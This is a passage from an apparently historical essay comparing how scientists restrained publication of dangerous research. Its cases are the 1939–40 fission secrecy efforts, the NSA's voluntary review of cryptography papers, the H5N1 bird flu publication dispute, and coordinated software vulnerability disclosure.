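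His decision resembles the unilateralist's curse because one optimist was enough to release the information. But he also doubted that the others would keep their word, and greater agreement about the danger would not have removed that doubt. He suffered no penalty for refusing. George Pegram, who had the final say at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless without knowing how many other laboratories had agreed to it, and the Columbia papers were published.

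On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the war office. Weart concludes that the French publication prompted officially supported research in both countries. This is strong evidence that publication mattered, although it doesn't show how long silence would have delayed that research. German scientists were outside the proposed pact and could have done the experiment themselves, though it was difficult and only two groups were attempting it at the time.

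### The Breit committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, continued. Szilard asked a new American government committee on uranium to organise secrecy. He also suggested paying young physicists extra for the publications they gave up, to address the same problem of lost credit that Hagendorff raises for machine learning. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

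Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper of his own on reactors in February and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping this result secret, but Pegram eventually asked Fermi not to publish it.

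In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official effort to withhold such work. None existed, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

Persuading authors individually couldn't work for long. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. McMillan and Abelson had not seen how their work related to fission, so an appeal to their consciences would have achieved nothing.

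Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a better system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he persuaded a committee of its research council to take up censorship. As chairman of a subcommittee on uranium, he wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send him papers related to fission before publication. His committee would mail the papers to other physicists for comment, then clear the harmless ones and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

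The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all publication on fission in the United States, about a year and a half before the country entered the war. Weart emphasises that physicists ran the system without government participation.

Breit had an easier job than Szilard because he needed the cooperation of a few editors rather than trust between laboratories in several countries. Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office, and authors he rejected had no preprint server to use instead. Reviewers who knew the whole field could also catch a paper whose authors had missed its significance.

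The war also changed people's minds. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army when Breit's letters arrived. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that they were "essentially on a war basis". Since British, French and German scientists had already stopped publishing, an American who withheld a paper ran less risk of losing credit to a foreign rival.

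Recording the original dates made it easier for researchers to withhold their work, but it can't explain why the second attempt succeeded, because the 1939 plan had offered much the same protection. A promise of credit does little to reassure a researcher who expects others to break the agreement. In 1940 the editors could make that promise believable because they controlled what was published.

### Effects of the silence

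The best evidence that the secrecy did some good is a German error about carbon. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure could have led them to a different approach and conceivably changed the course of the war. The secrecy hindered friendly scientists too. The French researchers who escaped to England had also committed themselves to deuterium, and the British followed their lead.

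According to a familiar story, the silence backfired by drawing Soviet attention to the secret. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov is supposed to have noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American and British journals, correctly inferred that those countries were working on a bomb, and warned Stalin.

Even if the story is accurate, Soviet physicists already knew about the subject before they noticed the silence. Igor Kurchatov and others had written to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium around the time of the French publication in 1939, and several Soviet groups had worked on the theory of reactors. Soviet scientists also gave little thought to carbon at first, which suggests that the embargo hid a useful result from them even if it later revealed that an American programme existed. Journals can make a gap less obvious by continuing to print harmless papers, but readers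 will notice it if reviewers have to withhold most of the interesting work.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. Until the 1970s it had little competition in cryptography, the science of codes. Then banks and other businesses began sending valuable information between computers, and university researchers became interested in how to protect it.

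In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at an upcoming symposium might violate arms export law, which also covered technical information about codes. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The agency denied that he wrote on its behalf, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The institute held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing.

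Around the same time, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device. The Patent Office responded with a secrecy order. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date for the order. After protests and wide press coverage, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

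The NSA also influenced research funding. In 1980 its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected to Leonard Adleman's and Ronald Rivest's grant proposals to the National Science Foundation. He wrote that publishing the probable results would harm national security, and he invited both men to discuss NSA funding instead. The foundation funded the research anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to sixty days while officials decided whether to classify them. Rivest's university, MIT, already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so it considered this requirement unnecessary and negotiated different wording.

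The NSA's concerns were reasonable in principle. A published paper could alert a foreign government that its codes were weak, leading it to replace codes the NSA could read. American codes also stayed in use for decades, and the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030. But outsiders couldn't check how much harm any particular paper would do.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that Inman wanted an agreement with the researchers and warned that the NSA might otherwise ask for legislation. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents universities and colleges, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

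The discussions took place under the threat of legal restrictions. The NSA maintained that existing arms regulations let the government restrain publication. It also suggested new legislation, and Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that under either version, publishing covered work without a licence would have been a crime. However, a 1978 Justice Department memorandum had concluded that using the arms regulations to restrain private cryptographic research was unconstitutional. Because the memorandum was internal and not binding, researchers could not rely on it.

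The group rejected compulsory review. Its members had neither sought nor received security clearances, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a voluntary scheme. In 1981 they recommended a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would promptly propose any changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the advice.

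An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author's peers would choose none of the members. The panel could advise on national security, but it was far from the professional self-government that the AAUP means when it defends academic freedom.

Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He objected to any restraint, partly because basic research was so hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. Landau writes that Davida thought electronic espionage against poorly protected businesses was a greater risk to the country than the publication of good codes.

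Other academics shared his unease. Pierce notes that an AAUP subcommittee protested the government's actions in this area, and that one cryptographer turned down a National Science Foundation grant because he feared NSA control. In June 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* compared the request to the atomic scientists' self-censorship and warned that refusing could bring harsher legal restrictions. Davida's slippery slope could therefore also support cooperation, since researchers who wanted to avoid compulsion had a reason to make the voluntary scheme work.

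### What became of the scheme

Accounts differ sharply on how well the scheme worked. Pierce said in 1984 that it had failed, quoting the writer James Bamford's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure by 1982. Landau gives 35 for the same year, possibly from an earlier count, and more than 500 by January 1988. Wallerstein estimated that the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so even the lower figure suggests that a substantial minority took part. Some of those papers may have come from places like MIT that sent their work to the agency anyway.

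The NSA objected to only two papers in the early batch, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau found that the agency later requested changes to "a small number" of papers, and that at least one researcher did not publish some work because of an NSA request. Outsiders cannot tell whether withholding that work protected anything important.

The NSA was not entirely happy either, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, since authors could send manuscripts to a journal and the agency at the same time. One arguably already had in 1978, when Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman published RSA, the first practical system that let people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key.

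A patent case shows how much calmer relations between the NSA and researchers later became. In 1986 Shamir and two Israeli colleagues applied for an American patent on a method for proving one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. At the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order in January 1987. The three had already lectured on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States, but the order required them to warn every American they had told that disclosure could mean prison. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days the Patent Office had rescinded the order. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help. Landau observes that the agency had reason to stay on good terms with researchers, because they were sending it their papers.

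The trial lasted longer than its critics had predicted. A report on encryption policy by a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994) found the "two-year experiment" still running after fourteen years, with no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also described the procedure as still in effect. It seems to have faded because it became unimportant. Reviewing academic manuscripts could not settle the main disputes of the 1990s, which were about whether companies could export strong encryption and about the Clipper chip, a government-designed device that let authorities with legal permission decode calls.

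### How the two attempts compare

Both fields were small. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other. Only two groups were doing the crucial fission experiment in early 1939, yet the physicists' pact still collapsed. An agreement is easier to negotiate in a small field, but that doesn't help much if a single refusal can defeat it. The cryptography scheme could tolerate refusals because the NSA was looking for the occasional harmful paper, whereas Szilard wanted to keep a whole line of research private.

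In 1939, physicists disagreed about how likely a bomb was. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of early reactions to the discovery, describes the possibility as common knowledge that received little serious analysis. By the summer of 1940, American physicists largely agreed about the danger and knew which enemy they wanted to keep the results from. Cryptographers never reached a similar agreement with the NSA, which could not show them its evidence. They could cooperate without being convinced because the agency usually asked for no changes. The scheme's long life is therefore weak evidence that researchers will voluntarily accept serious restrictions.

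Breit's committee worked without a legal threat, although war had made secrecy seem normal. The cryptographers negotiated with an agency that had said it might seek legislation, and some of them had already received secrecy orders or warnings of prosecution. Many may have sent in their papers anyway, as MIT did before the study group reported. But the scheme isn't evidence that a purely professional rule would have worked, because nobody tried one without the NSA's involvement and the possibility of legislation.

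Voluntary censorship needs more than a threat of law or a war to succeed. Pierce recalls that the American government had little success when it asked reporters to censor themselves during the First World War, because the information appeared in publications that had not joined the scheme. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that identified the kinds of military information to withhold. The NSA had a similar advantage in cryptography, because it used codes itself and could usually tell which papers affected its work. Wallerstein cautioned that the government would find it far harder to judge the possible effects of a single paper in other sciences.

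## Journal editors and the bird flu papers

In 2003 the editors of leading life-science journals announced that they would sometimes refuse to publish sound research because terrorists might use it. Letters containing anthrax had killed Americans in 2001, and members of Congress had criticised the journal *Science* for printing a paper on synthetic poliovirus. The federal government was also considering new legal requirements, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), a Congressional Research Service report for Congress. Like the cryptographers who agreed to send their papers to the NSA, the editors volunteered to do something that the government might otherwise have required.

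Journal editors met in Washington in January 2003 with scientists and officials, and set out their position in the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003). They wrote that some information "presents enough risk of use by terrorists that it should not be published", although they could not define such information. They said that an editor who concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits to society should have it modified or not publish it. The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), several federal officials, and Eckard Wimmer, one of the poliovirus paper's authors.

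The signatories also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. This promise is hard to keep while withholding information, because the details needed to repeat an experiment are often the ones a terrorist would need. The signatories left each editor to resolve the conflict. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected within months, in *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003).

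### How the security review worked

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which had urged the National Academy of Sciences to organise the January meeting, developed one of the more thorough procedures. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe in *Biorisk Management Case Study* how its sixteen journals handle submissions. Software searches each manuscript for worrying keywords, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a government list. Reviewers also answer questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief looks at the paper and can refer it to a committee.

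That committee includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government established in 2005. The board's voting members are experts in biology, law, security and other fields. It advises the government and researchers but has no power over journals.

*Nature* and its sister journals relied more on editors' discretion. Under their policy, an editor could consult outside security advisers and would share any concern with a small group that included the editor-in-chief. The journal's editor then made the decision. The publisher expected the risks of a paper to outweigh its benefits "only very rarely (if at all)".

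The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall reported to the NSABB, in *Journal Review Policies WG Update*, that no journal had a policy for a worrying manuscript that it rejected on scientific grounds. The author could submit it elsewhere. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, described a meeting at which participants discussed whether to warn other journals about such a paper but did not reach a decision. Many also advised against contacting the author's university unless there was evidence of misconduct.

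The unilateralist's curse applies to journals as well as researchers, because an author whose paper is rejected as too dangerous needs only one other editor to consider it safe.

### How many papers editors refused

Most journals had no written policy on dual-use research. The bioethicist David Resnik and two colleagues drew a random sample of 400 biomedical journals, removed those unlikely to receive dual-use papers and surveyed the rest. As Resnik reports in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), 155 replied. Twelve of these (7.7%) had a written policy, and nine (5.8%) said they had reviewed dual-use research in the previous five years. Some editors had never heard the term. One seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review, according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

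An earlier survey by van Aken and Hunger, which Resnik also cites, found that only a quarter of 28 major journals that regularly published research with possible security implications had a policy. That figure is more relevant than Resnik's average because these journals were the most likely to need a policy, while a dentistry journal, for example, has little need for one on bioweapons.

Editors who reviewed papers for security risks almost never rejected one. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had rejected a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. Gordon and colleagues found that the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted one for that reason either, though they had published some with editorials. The NSABB reviewed only six manuscripts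 between 2005 and 2012. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the most controversial papers on viruses, including one on synthesising horsepox, and reports that editors and their advisers ultimately approved all of them.

There were a few exceptions. In a letter replying to Casadevall's editorial, Stuart Nightingale (2015) recalled an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two papers over such concerns. One paper's author had refused to make the changes she wanted. Another journal then published that paper, so her rejection delayed it without protecting anyone.

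Editors may have had more influence through private requests. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several cases where an editor persuaded authors to redact or modify details. Yet Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, knew of no security redaction in the life sciences before that year. Both accounts could be right if authors changed their wording during review, since readers would see only the final version.

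The low counts could therefore mean either that dangerous papers are rare or that editors are failing to recognise them. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) points out that nobody collects figures across journals on papers rejected or changed for security reasons, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

### Early disagreements with the government

Two papers in 2005 showed how editors would treat official advice. One described the reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The NSABB voted unanimously for publication but suggested some changes to the text. *Science* published the paper without those changes. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, who had signed the 2003 statement, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

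The other paper modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply. *PNAS* had accepted it and sent advance copies to reporters when a health official asked the journal not to publish. The editors delayed the paper and met officials to hear their objections, then printed it unchanged, with a commentary by the president of the National Academy of Sciences.

### The request to redact

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely passes between people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013, the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, independently showed that genetic changes could let H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and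 Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

Supporters of the work hoped it would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare for it. Critics feared that the papers would help someone make such a strain, or that a modified virus would escape from a laboratory. The possible harm was very uncertain. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, give a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a strain that spread between people were about as lethal as ordinary H5N1. They add that the laboratory strains were less deadly, at least to ferrets.

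The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both teams, asked the NSABB to review the manuscripts. In its first review, which began in October 2011, the board concluded that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. It recommended that the authors publish their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also recommended that they explain the public-health purpose of the work and the safety measures they had taken.

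The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, passed this advice to the authors and journals in December. The department had no authority to enforce it, but both journals delayed publication while the discussion continued.

### Who would receive the missing details

The board still wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the details, and it urged the government to create a secure way of sharing them. The government promised to do so, but no such system existed.

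Breit's committee had managed something similar in 1940, when it sent sensitive fission papers to selected physicists, but it was dealing with one field in one country. The bird flu papers came from a Dutch and an American laboratory, were under review at an American and a British journal, and concerned a virus that had infected people in at least fifteen countries. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of any authority able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers.

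International agreements made the problem worse. Laboratories depend on countries with outbreaks to send them virus samples, and under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework those countries are supposed to share in the benefits of the resulting research. A country that supplied samples and was then refused the findings might stop sending samples, so managed access could have damaged the surveillance meant to detect a pandemic.

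American policy was also poorly suited to partial secrecy. A 1985 presidential directive required the government to leave fundamental research open unless national security required classifying it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* argues that classification was impractical for the H5N1 papers because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls were the only other legal route to redaction.

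The board had proposed a reasonable compromise, redaction with managed access, but nobody could carry out the second part. Redaction alone would have kept the details from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

### The board changes its advice

In February 2012 the WHO convened a small group of public-health and influenza experts. They concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks and recommended publishing both papers in full, after a campaign to explain the research to the public. They too considered giving the details only to selected readers, but found the legal complications too great. Their backgrounds made them better qualified to judge the papers' benefits than the risk of misuse.

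NIH then asked the authors for revised manuscripts and the NSABB for a second review. The board met at the end of March and reversed its advice. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of a revised version of Fouchier's.

The board said it had new information from the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and a classified security briefing. The majority decided that the data posed no immediate threat and might help health officials monitor the virus. Members also considered how withholding the papers would affect pandemic preparations and international relations, but the board did not disclose how much weight it gave each factor. One dissenting member complained to NIH that a flawed review process had produced flawed decisions.

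The government accepted the new advice, and both journals published revised papers. The limit delayed publication by several months but did not lead to redaction. Because the board changed its advice before either journal announced a final decision, it is impossible to know whether the editors would otherwise have cut the papers.

*Nature*'s editors commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and emphasised that outside recommendations did not bind them. They also said they would no longer consider redacting key details from any paper or restricting those details to selected readers. They could therefore only publish a dangerous paper in full or reject it, although the 2003 statement had also allowed modification.

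A case the following year suggests that they gave up on redaction too soon. In 2013, researchers at California's health department discovered a new botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin seemed to neutralise. They chose to withhold its genetic sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must release such data. Later tests showed that existing antitoxins did work. The case differed from the bird flu papers in three ways: the researchers wanted the restriction, it covered one clearly defined piece of information, and an effective antitoxin would remove the main reason for it.

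### The moratorium, the funders and the export licence

Early in 2012, while the argument over publication continued, many leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary moratorium on research into the transmission of modified H5N1 viruses, to give governments and other scientists time to discuss the work. The teams that had written the two papers took part. The moratorium ended in January 2013.

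Agreeing to pause was easier than agreeing to redact, because researchers lost only time and, by stopping together, ran little risk that a rival would overtake them. Fear of being overtaken had helped to undo Szilard's pact in 1939. But the moratorium was only partly a matter of professional self-restraint, because the Department of Health and Human Services announced that federal agencies conducting or funding such work would observe it too. A laboratory that continued the work would have risked its main source of money as well as its reputation.

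Funding gave the government its main influence over American scientists throughout the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* notes that the NSABB's findings had no legal force, but a researcher who ignored them could lose grants. In March 2012, the government began to formalize this influence with a policy that required agencies to review the research they sponsored on listed pathogens and toxins, and to agree on a plan for reducing the risks of any dangerous project. The plan could specify how the researchers would communicate their results, and an agency could write it into the grant. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop the funding.

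The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technical knowledge and required him to obtain a licence before sending the final version to *Science*. He objected that this restricted basic science, but he applied, and the government granted the licence. The government could therefore have legally barred one of the two papers from leaving the country, although the public debate was mostly about what the editors would choose to do.

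### Resnik's case for self-regulation

In *Can Scientists Regulate the Publication of Dual Use Research?* (2010), Resnik argues that scientists can control the publication of dangerous work themselves if they are committed to developing effective policies and to a culture in which everyone involved shares responsibility. In his later chapter, he writes that this would require review procedures at journals, committees and enforceable rules at universities, codes of conduct from professional societies, and training for researchers.

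He prefers self-regulation mainly because government restrictions can badly damage science. They discourage collaboration and criticism, and politicians may use them to interfere with findings they dislike. Even the threat of censorship could deter researchers from useful work.

Resnik also appeals to history. In the early 1970s, when biologists began moving genes between organisms, the public feared that dangerous microbes would escape. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975, proposed safety rules and recommended a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest experiments. NIH issued guidelines the next year, and researchers often followed them even when NIH did not fund their work. He contrasts this with experiments on human subjects, where scientists failed to police themselves. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, researchers deceived black men with syphilis and kept them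 from receiving penicillin. Public anger over such abuses led to extensive regulation.

The Asilomar example supports self-regulation of laboratory work better than of publishing, because biologists who followed the safety rules could still publish everything they found. The scientists' rules also soon gained a funder's backing, since NIH could attach its guidelines to grants.

Resnik acknowledges weaknesses in each measure. A microbiologist who violates the ASM's code of ethics can keep working, because microbiologists don't need a licence from the society. Universities can suspend or dismiss people, so their rules could be more effective, but he suspects that very few have adopted rules on dual-use research because universities seldom create such oversight without a legal or financial threat. He expects stricter government control if scientists fail to act, particularly after a disaster.

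### Whether scientists can judge the danger

Evans and colleagues think Resnik's approach leaves the decision with the wrong people. Whether a terrorist group could use a paper is a question about security, which most biologists and editors know little about, and the evidence may be classified. Biologists and editors also have reasons to favour publication, because researchers need papers to advance their careers and publishers make money from them. Even if most editors are careful, some will eventually publish something catastrophic.

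Their example is Kennedy's remark about the 1918 virus, which shows that an editor was willing to overrule a board with more security expertise than he had. But the board had unanimously supported publication, so the example does not show that editors had made a dangerous mistake.

The bird flu case shows that more security information does not necessarily lead to more secrecy. The NSABB favoured publication after its members received a secret briefing that the editors could not have evaluated. But the board's first and second decisions could not both have been right on the same facts, and outsiders had to trust that the new facts justified the change. Cryptographers had faced a similar problem with the NSA.

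Evans and colleagues conclude that governments may sometimes restrict publication by law. For example, if a laboratory discovered an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious and deadly as smallpox, the government could limit the method to people who need it to develop protection. They want independent oversight and accountability in addition to an official's cost-benefit judgment, since authoritarian governments also use such judgments to justify censorship.

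Resnik concedes that scientists often lack the necessary expertise and have an interest in publishing, and journals such as *Nature* already allow editors to consult security specialists. The disagreement is about who should decide when the specialists object and the editor is unconvinced. The editor seems the better choice for ordinary papers, because a mistaken refusal suppresses useful science and a government may have its own reasons for secrecy. The smallpox example is much harder to leave to an editor, especially since a second editor could accept what the first refused.

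### Review before the paper exists

Another objection is that journal review comes too late, whoever conducts it. By the time researchers submit a manuscript, they may have discussed the results with colleagues and presented them at conferences. They have also spent years on work for which they expect credit. A National Research Council committee made this argument in 2004 and recommended starting review at the earliest stages of research. The bird flu papers supported its case, since NIH did not know what its grantees had produced until they submitted their manuscripts.

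Editors largely agreed. Nightingale reports that those at the 2008 meeting did not want to be the only gatekeepers and asked for checks from the start of a project onwards. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that in Britain, two research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, had already adopted procedures in 2005 for reviewing grant applications for research that could be misused.

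In its first review under the 2012 US policy, NIH examined 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten as dual-use research of concern. Seven of the ten were on influenza. From September 2015, universities also had to screen research on fifteen listed agents.

Lists make early review manageable, but they miss dangerous work that does not involve a listed agent. Resnik notes that none of the usual university committees would have reviewed the milk-supply model, because its authors handled no pathogens, animals or human subjects.

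The government also became more willing to stop research rather than argue about publication later. In October 2014, it paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. The NSABB concluded in 2016 that researchers should not do some studies. It also acknowledged that the government had no authority to redact papers it did not own or control, and that attempts to create a system for restricted sharing had failed. Such a system had been half of the board's original proposal in the bird flu dispute four years earlier.

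American funding policy has remained unsettled since then. Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) recount in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* that the government asked the NSABB to reassess its rules in February 2022. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. An executive order of May 2025 instead required officials to revise or replace that policy and to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. It also provided for grant terms under which violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty is much heavier than any a journal can impose, but it does not affect researchers without federal funding.

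Some publishers now have firmer rules than the editors of 2003 did. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, requires editors to decline a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs its benefits, and lets the publisher retract or remove one already published.

Preprint servers set their own rules. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting a paper. It also found that three popular biology servers differed in what they checked for. Poste and Gillum (2023) describe a team that posted detailed instructions for hacking the air-pressure systems that keep pathogens inside laboratories. The study did not meet the criteria for government review. Gillum and Poste, who signed the editors' statement twenty years earlier, argued that the team could have told the manufacturers and laboratory-safety officials privately,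 as software researchers do when they find a flaw.

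## Deadlines for publishing software vulnerabilities

Software researchers first left the timing of publication to the software's makers, and then many tried publishing everything at once. After years of argument, they settled on coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling the maker about a vulnerability before publishing it.

### From private reports to fixed deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has collected reports of software flaws since 1988, when a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. For its first decade, it passed reports to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. It generally published nothing until a fix was ready, so a vendor could delay publication indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

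Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for the vendor. From 1993, many did so on a mailing list called Bugtraq. This put pressure on vendors, but attackers could read the list too.

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise in which it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC 2000). Route Fifty (2000) described the policy as fuller, though not total, disclosure. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC still would not publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC defends the deadline partly by arguing that, without a responsible way to publish, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

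Google's researchers came to a similar conclusion later. In 2014 the company set up Project Zero to look for flaws in its own and other companies' software. Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its disclosure FAQ that for over a decade its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero calls that practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", although the term now usually also covers disclosure with a deadline.

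Delay matters more if attackers also know about the flaw. Project Zero believes attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws it reports, although it can rarely confirm this in a particular case.

### How a coordinated case works

The researcher first sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw. If the researcher can't reach the vendor, or the flaw affects many products, they can ask CERT/CC to coordinate. CERT/CC forwards the report with the researcher's name unless the researcher objects. It counts the time until publication from its first attempt to contact the vendor.

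The vendor should then acknowledge the report and work out whether the flaw is real. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn companies that build the software into their own products, and publishes anyway. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. Vendors therefore have a reason to read reports carefully before dismissing them.

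During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a fix. Researchers often help, and Project Zero has sometimes found that a vendor's first fix was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. CERT/CC may also tell other vendors, trusted experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure about the vulnerability during this period, but Project Zero usually refuses requests to share details beyond the vendor because, in its experience, wider sharing leads to leaks and slower fixes.

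The case ends with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and the fix. It normally includes a CVE ID, a shared catalogue number for the flaw. CERT/CC credits the researcher by name and publishes the vendor's statement even if the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

### Forty-five days or ninety

CERT/CC's deadline is half as long as Project Zero's, but it is also much more flexible.

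| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Vendor needs longer | Negotiable, especially if a standard or an operating system's core must change | Up to 14 more days, if the vendor commits to a fix in that time |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days |
| Vendor meets the deadline | Details on the agreed date | Details 30 days after the fix |
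| Public notice before then | None | Vendor, product and dates, within about a week |

CERT/CC considers a 45-day deadline tough for a large organisation to meet and may decide not to publish a flaw at all. Google's Project Zero allows few exceptions and reports extending its deadline in ten of about 2,100 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days. Strictness helps Project Zero because Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws it reports, and they could accuse it of favouritism if it negotiated each deadline separately.

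Project Zero added the early public notice in July 2025. Willis (2025) explained in the announcement that a fix can take a long time to reach users after it is written. A chip maker might correct its software promptly, for example, while phone manufacturers take months to include the correction in their own updates. Project Zero now names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, so that the manufacturers know to ask about it. It gives no technical details before the deadline.

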